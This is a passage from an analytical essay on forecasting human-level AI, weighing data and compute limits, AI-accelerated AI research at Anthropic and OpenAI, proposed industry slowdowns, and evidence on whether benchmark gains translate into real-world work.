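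A more ambitious reply is that AI will speed up economic growth, which would raise the limit on spending. That could happen, but only if AI can already do a large share of the world's work, so it is a weak reason to expect the spending needed to build such AI.

### Data

Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and expected this to grow by only 50% by 2030. Developers usually enlarge the model and its training data together, so a 100-fold increase in compute requires roughly ten times as much data. Images, video and audio might triple the supply, and developers can train a model on good text more than once. Epoch AI's estimate of the usable total had a 50-fold range because it is hard to know how much of the material is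 worth training on.

One way around the shortage is for AI to generate its own training material. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A developer can produce as many attempts as its computing power allows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from this and other techniques applied after pretraining.

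OpenAI has since published its models' perplexity, a measure of pretraining that is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same score. OpenAI's models became far better at mathematics and programming over those years, so most of the gain must have come from training done after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was large.

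This is good evidence that a shortage of text had not stopped progress by late 2026, but the details are less certain. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming, and it is harder to use for work whose quality only an experienced person can judge. It also makes up for a shortage of data by using more computing power, so the spending limit still applies.

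### Better algorithms

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Answering a question from a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate, so the rate evidently varies widely between tests.

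The 13-fold figure shows how quickly an existing ability becomes cheaper, and it probably exaggerates how much the best models gain from better algorithms. Prices also fall because chips get cheaper, because companies accept lower profits, and because small models can learn from the answers of large ones, which somebody must first have paid to train. If algorithms did improve 13-fold every year, a slowdown in chip spending would hardly matter.

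Algorithmic progress also depends on computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which research labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important:

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

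Suppose labour grows 1.5-fold a year. If computing power grows 2.6-fold, research output roughly doubles every year. If computing power grows only 1.37-fold, as it might once spending is tied to the economy, output grows about 1.4-fold. In this model, a slowdown in spending hinders progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Much faster growth in labour could offset this, and AI systems that do research would make such growth possible.

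### AI doing AI research

Better AI can do more research, which produces still better AI. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its ability doubles the research done each month. Suppose also that each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months and the third less than 7. The times shrink so fast that any number of doublings would fit into 48 months. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the one before, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows.

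If computing power stays fixed, doubling the labour in Cotra's model multiplies research output by only √2, or about 1.41. With the same factor of 1.5, the second doubling then takes 12 × 1.5/1.41 = 12.7 months, so the loop slows down slightly instead of exploding. In reality computing power is growing, which speeds up the loop, but only a small change in the assumptions separates the two outcomes.

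Researchers have not agreed on these numbers. Field and colleagues cite critics such as François Chollet, who expect diminishing returns or other basic constraints to prevent an intelligence explosion. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that progress until 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically", for example if AI speeds up AI research.

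AI companies have since published data on how much AI helps with their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a September progress report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028, but warned that overall progress probably won't be as fast as the growth in measures such as the amount of code written.

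OpenAI's later figures, from November, show that its agents help much more with some research tasks than with others. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 29% of tasks that involved building environments to train and test models. Staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but the median researcher was using about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up from $1,500 in September.

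OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their most advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. This estimate is rough, since ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one, but it is far lower than Anthropic's figure from two weeks earlier.

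### METR's study at Anthropic

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in earlier years. The finding came from four researchers who spent 11 weeks at the company, using internal data and about 15 staff interviews. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the result that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

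METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. If so, all of it came from better algorithms and other methods, and Cotra estimates how much more research labour that would take. Suppose computing power and algorithms normally each contribute half of progress. To double the rate of progress while computing power grows as before, the contribution from algorithms has to triple, from one half to one and a half. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling research output through labour alone takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra then allows for a smaller role for computing power, which lowers the figure, and for ideas getting harder to find, which raises it. The final estimate, which is very uncertain, is a tenfold increase in labour.

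Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. However, Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not a gain for the whole company. The calculation can also be read less dramatically, because if ten times the labour only doubles the pace of progress, other bottlenecks are cancelling out most of the extra labour.

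A more damaging objection is that Anthropic may simply have made the same jump as OpenAI, a year later. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, and each company sped up only once. METR's own numbers fit this explanation fairly well, since the speed-up was only 1.4-fold when METR included models from all developers. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and also attributed it to reasoning models.

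METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 but thinks AI now accounts for most of the faster pace. If the speed-up was a one-off jump, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at a steady, faster rate, while a feedback loop should make them rise faster and faster. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7-fold in its technical report on the Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae reports that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The higher figure points towards a feedback loop, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

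OpenAI's results are a reason for caution. iXBT reports that OpenAI's best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the same index. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for the period since late 2024, even though OpenAI's researchers also use agents all day. Mother Jones considered OpenAI's data richer than METR's and OpenAI's conclusion much more modest. The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect, though, because OpenAI's baseline comes from after its own jump, while Anthropic's comes from before its jump.

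Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the evidence that Anthropic withheld, and even that might not be enough. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

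Critics also question METR's independence, since it needs Anthropic's cooperation to do such work. METR accepts free use of AI companies' models but takes no payment from them. It disclosed that one co-author had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR has also disputed Anthropic's account, finding that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

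METR saw no convincing sign that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Cotra writes that simply extrapolating the speed-up would lead to superintelligence within a year. That assumes the loop keeps strengthening, which the public evidence doesn't yet show. METR was told that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers had seen signs that this might change soon.

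If this growth does change, outsiders may be slow to find out. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for their own use. They thought that releasing it would help competitors, and that the computing power needed to serve customers would be more valuable for research. Forecasts based on public models would then lag behind the most advanced AI.

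### Deliberate limits

People could also choose to slow progress. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

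On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further and proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. They suggested perplexity as the measure.

A limit on perplexity might not slow AI much. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same score, so such a limit would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because their models divide text into different units and learn from different data. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised similar objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate, but warned that the measure is easy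 to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

There is little sign so far that the calls for limits have slowed progress. METR measured the faster progress in the same weeks that Amodei was asking for a slower pace. A company with $895 billion in commitments needs rapidly growing revenue to meet them, and no company wants to stop alone. Still, industry leaders rarely ask for limits on their own main product, and a serious accident could persuade governments to support such limits.

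Many forecasts leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. The HLMI question in the AI Impacts survey assumes that science continues without major disruption, and respondents may have disagreed about whether a negotiated slowdown would count as one. The AI Futures Project's November dates explicitly assume that nobody slows development on purpose. Readers who want an overall forecast have to factor in the chance of a slowdown themselves. If a forecaster gives some level of AI a 60% chance by 2030 without a slowdown and 20% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. Including the chance of a slowdown therefore moves the forecaster's median date from before 2030 to after it, with no change in their view of the technology.

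## Do rising test scores lead to human-level work?

Even if nobody limits AI, chips remain available and every measured trend continues, a forecaster could predict every test score correctly and still get the date of HLMI wrong. Test trends only give dates for the tested tasks, and HLMI requires all the others too, so the forecaster also has to assume how far the untested tasks lag behind. Test designers need tasks that take a few hours, come with complete instructions and are easy to grade, and AI companies also find it easiest to train models on such tasks. The untested tasks are therefore probably harder for AI, but nobody has measured how much harder.

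### Methods, products and working habits

The best-known version of this objection comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They distinguish between developing AI methods that give models new abilities, building products with those methods, and getting people to adopt the products, with separate limits on how fast each stage can happen.

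A high test score may not show that a system can do the related job. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. The score is much weaker evidence that a model can prepare a court filing, where there is no single right answer and good lawyers disagree about strategy. Forecasting questions can have the same weakness. Metaculus users gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

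Turning a method into a dependable product takes feedback from real use, which comes slowly when mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. Tests can also miss serious faults. The health software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a prediction is too late to help.

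Adoption can take even longer. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work around it.

Only part of this argument bears on the date of HLMI, which depends on feasibility rather than adoption. The gap between test scores and dependable work is a reason to expect a later date. The history of electricity is a reason to expect slow economic change, which Narayanan and Kapoor say they would expect even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

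They also doubt that it is useful to call AI more intelligent than people who use it. The AI Impacts definition compares unaided machines with human workers, but does not specify whether those workers may use AI. If they may, HLMI requires a machine working alone to outperform a person working with AI, which is a higher standard than many respondents probably had in mind.

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. By July 2026, AI agents had probably matched skilled people on the Forecasting Research Institute's test. That does not refute the first prediction, but AI cannot improve much further without refuting it.

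That month Narayanan gave a keynote at a major machine-learning conference. The pair published it in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He stood by the argument, barring a discontinuity such as AI that improves itself. He also agreed that AGI is in one sense already here, because today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved. But he thought language models were nowhere close to having the flashes of insight that connect distant fields, with a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics.

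AI solved one Millennium Prize problem in September and helped to prove another in November, so the exceptions no longer look narrow. But computers can check answers in mathematics, and the evidence is weaker for work that is harder to check. An August essay based on two case studies, listed in AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance*, claims in its title that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

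### Testing office work

One way to narrow the gap between tests and jobs is to build tests from tasks that workers do. Mertens and colleagues, at MIT, started with the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. They kept those for which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, according to GPT-4's estimates. They then had 41 models attempt realistic examples of these tasks, and people with experience of the work graded more than 60,000 answers on a scale from 1 to 9. A grade of 7 means a manager would accept the answer without changes.

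| Quality of the answer | All models in the study | Projection for the best models in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable without changes | 60% | 88–97% |
| At least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% | 78–91% |

Newer models did better on both short and long tasks, and in nearly all groups of occupations. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that AI is improving only at coding and other work that a computer can grade.

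Success also fell much less with task length than it does in METR's tests. A task ten times as long reduced the success rate by only about 7 percentage points. Time horizons are therefore hard to compare between the two studies, because when the curve is nearly flat, a small rise in the success rate lengthens the horizon a lot. The horizon on the MIT tasks doubled every 2.7 months, apparently faster than METR's trend, but METR's curve is about four times as steep, so the same improvement would double its horizon in about 11 months. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to follow the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 points a year. At 80% success, the horizon never exceeded about five minutes.

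They call their projection an upper bound because it assumes that AI keeps improving at the same pace, and they see reasons to expect a slowdown. But their data end in the third quarter of 2025, just before the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic, so the upper bound is too low if the faster pace lasts.

The more serious limit is that the models did not have to find a file, use a company's software or ask a colleague a question. Each prompt contained all the information they needed, and they were told to answer in at most 700 words. The success rate was highest for installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%, and lowest for legal work, at just under 50%. The study covered only work with a substantial written part and left out purely physical activities, so these rates do not mean that AI is better at repairing boilers than at law.

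Even 88 to 97% acceptable answers may not be enough for work that nobody checks. If an AI did ten such tasks a day and its failures were independent, it would avoid unacceptable answers on only 28 to 74% of days. HLMI requires a machine to fail less often than people do, but not to be perfect, since people also hand in unacceptable work.

### Much more code, slightly more software

AI has advanced further in software than in any other ordinary work, so better scores should lead to more output there first. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who now appear not to use AI have tools that the data do not show.

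The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

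The gain shrinks at each step from writing software to people using it. Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, more new apps appeared overall, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

Their explanation is that code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights,

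output = [(A⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2]^(−1/3)

where A is the code AI helps to produce and H is the human effort of reviewing and releasing it, both starting at 1. Tripling A raises output by 24%. Making A infinite raises it by only 26%, because the reviewers cannot keep up. If H triples as well, output triples.

In June, Narayanan and Kapoor used these results in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) to support what they call the "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which AI has compressed the middle layer, writing the code, while people still decide what to build and answer for what they deliver. They think better models alone will not change this. They understate the gap between code written and software released by comparing an eightfold rise in lines of code with a 30% rise in releases. The eightfold rise came from agents that work alongside a developer, which on their own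 raised releases by only 20%. The 30% rise came from all three generations of tools together, which raised lines of code about 17-fold.

The study cannot show whether better models would remove the bottleneck. People may do the reviewing because AI lacks the ability to do it well, which would be a reason to expect HLMI later, or because companies want somebody to be accountable, in which case HLMI could arrive while people still review. Demirer and colleagues expect the constraint to loosen if future models write code that needs less review or take over later stages. They also note that their data leave out software that companies build for internal use and allow them to judge quality only indirectly. A count of releases does not show how much each one contains.

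### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

AI agents can do some of the work of adapting a workplace to AI, such as writing the software that connects them to a company's records, or turning old manuals into instructions that a model can follow. Electric motors could not do the equivalent work of redesigning a factory, so people who expect rapid change think earlier technologies are a poor guide to AI. One of them is Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* that a class of technology that had never existed before could arrive within two years and would generate further advances. He argues that if AI advances as much as he thinks it will, it "cannot be treated as a normal technology".

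In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts much of the evidence for slow adoption (benchmarks can mislead, reliability lags and safety-critical industries change slowly) but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact.

The recent record gives the optimists some support. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected, and the share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 was above what most LEAP panellists had predicted. But Narayanan points out that some delays have nothing to do with computing. Trials of a new treatment often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. AI can speed up the paperwork, but it can't shorten the time it takes to see whether patients stay well. His argument is convincing for medicine but much less so for software, which has few such constraints.

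*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, separates the two questions by asking people to assume that the technology succeeds. In its "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if it is as cheap and reliable as a human worker. The scenario is close to HLMI, though HLMI requires every task. Economists gave the scenario a 14% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%.

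| Group | Annual growth, 2045–49 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Adults in the labour force, 2050 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60% | 57.7% |

The labour force, which includes people looking for work, made up 62.6% of American adults at the start of 2025. Economists expected that share to fall to about 59% by 2050 even without much progress in AI, mainly because the population is ageing. The further drop to 55% is equivalent to roughly 10 million jobs.

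These are large changes, but 3.5% growth would still be below America's average between 1951 and 1973. That is an odd forecast for an economy that has had cheap, reliable robots and superhuman software for twenty years. The economists most often attributed the modest growth to slow and uneven adoption. Some respondents may also not have taken the scenario literally, much as survey respondents put full automation of labour decades after HLMI.

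The economists' forecasts varied widely around the medians. When the researchers pooled the forecasts for the rapid scenario, the middle 80% of the probability for labour-force participation in 2050 ran from 45 to 65%. The long-run forecasts differed more because the economists disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy than because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Economic statistics may therefore be a poor guide to how close HLMI is. If these economists are right, growth could look fairly ordinary for years after HLMI arrives.

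Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts, about 3%, completed the survey. The final sample had 69 economists, who were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference. Participants spent about eight hours on the survey on average, so their answers are more considered than those in most polls. But nobody has observed an economy like the one in the scenario, so the economists had no more feedback to learn from than AI researchers have when they predict when HLMI will arrive.

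### Do current methods lack something?

AI may also lack an ability that no amount of progress on today's tests will supply. In early 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that just scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). In the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of the 475 researchers who responded agreed, according to *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* (zohaibahd).

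The sample is large enough for the majority to be clear, but the survey came from a scholarly association, so it may have reached few people at the leading companies. It is also old, having accompanied a panel of 24 researchers that worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Whether that progress supports or weakens the majority's view depends on whether reinforcement learning counts as a new approach, which the field has already adopted, or as more of the same.

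The Cybernews poll is much more recent but has only 103 respondents. Even if Cybernews had picked them at random, the 52.4% figure for those who said a fundamental breakthrough is needed could be off by about 10 points, and the results of a poll this small depend heavily on who chose to answer. The 22.3% who said that AGI already exists were using a loose definition, so their answers are not evidence that HLMI is close.

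The two answers conflict less than they seem to. About 66% of the respondents thought that AGI exists or will within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 of the 103 held that view and also said that AGI needs a breakthrough. Some may have answered carelessly, but others may expect the breakthrough soon, as Demis Hassabis does. In January 2026 he said that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs", according to Fortune (2026), and in May he predicted AGI for 2029 or 2030.

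### Reliability, learning on the job and physical skill

Most tests report the same score for an AI agent that solves the same 70% of the tasks every time and one that has a 70% chance of solving each task. A company could safely give the first agent the tasks it always solves, but would have to supervise the second on every task.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models repeatedly on two benchmarks to tell such cases apart. One of their twelve measures is the average over all tasks of

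(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The first agent gets 1 and the second gets 0.16. Other measures cover whether an agent copes with reworded instructions or faulty tools, and whether it can tell when it has failed. In his keynote, Narayanan said that overall reliability had risen by only 5 to 10 points over about two years, while accuracy shot up.

Slow growth in a consistency score can hide real progress. An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so it also gets 1. If its success rate on every task then rises to 50%, its consistency falls to zero, although it has become more useful. But consistency is only part of the overall result, and other evidence also suggests that reliability is improving slowly. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the estimated 80% horizon hardly grew between March and October 2026, while the 50% horizon more than doubled.

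Continual learning, the ability to keep improving with experience, is harder to judge. Hassabis and the association's panel named it as missing, along with better long-term memory. A new employee learns over months how a company works, and much of that knowledge is not written down. Narayanan finds that research on continual learning mostly tries to stop new training from erasing old skills, which is a more modest goal.

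Common tests hardly measure this ability. The MIT prompts supplied all the information, and METR compares AI with people who are new to each project, so an AI could do very well on both and still be worse than someone with five years in the job. METR's growing horizons are indirect evidence of progress, because longer tasks require some learning along the way. An agent that works for two days has to use what it found out on the first. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that what looks like one missing step may be several. Language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, for instance, but only for some kinds of task.

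There is even less evidence on physical skill. The most impressive results of 2026 were in mathematics and software, where a model can make many mistakes without breaking anything. Because a robot learning to work in people's homes doesn't have that freedom, robots may improve slowly, as self-driving cars have, rather than quickly, as AlphaZero did. In the Chicago survey's "slow" scenario for 2030, robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In its "moderate" scenario, they can do the dishes as fast as a person. Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance and the moderate one 47%, but both scenarios also covered office work and research, so the figures are not forecasts for robots alone.
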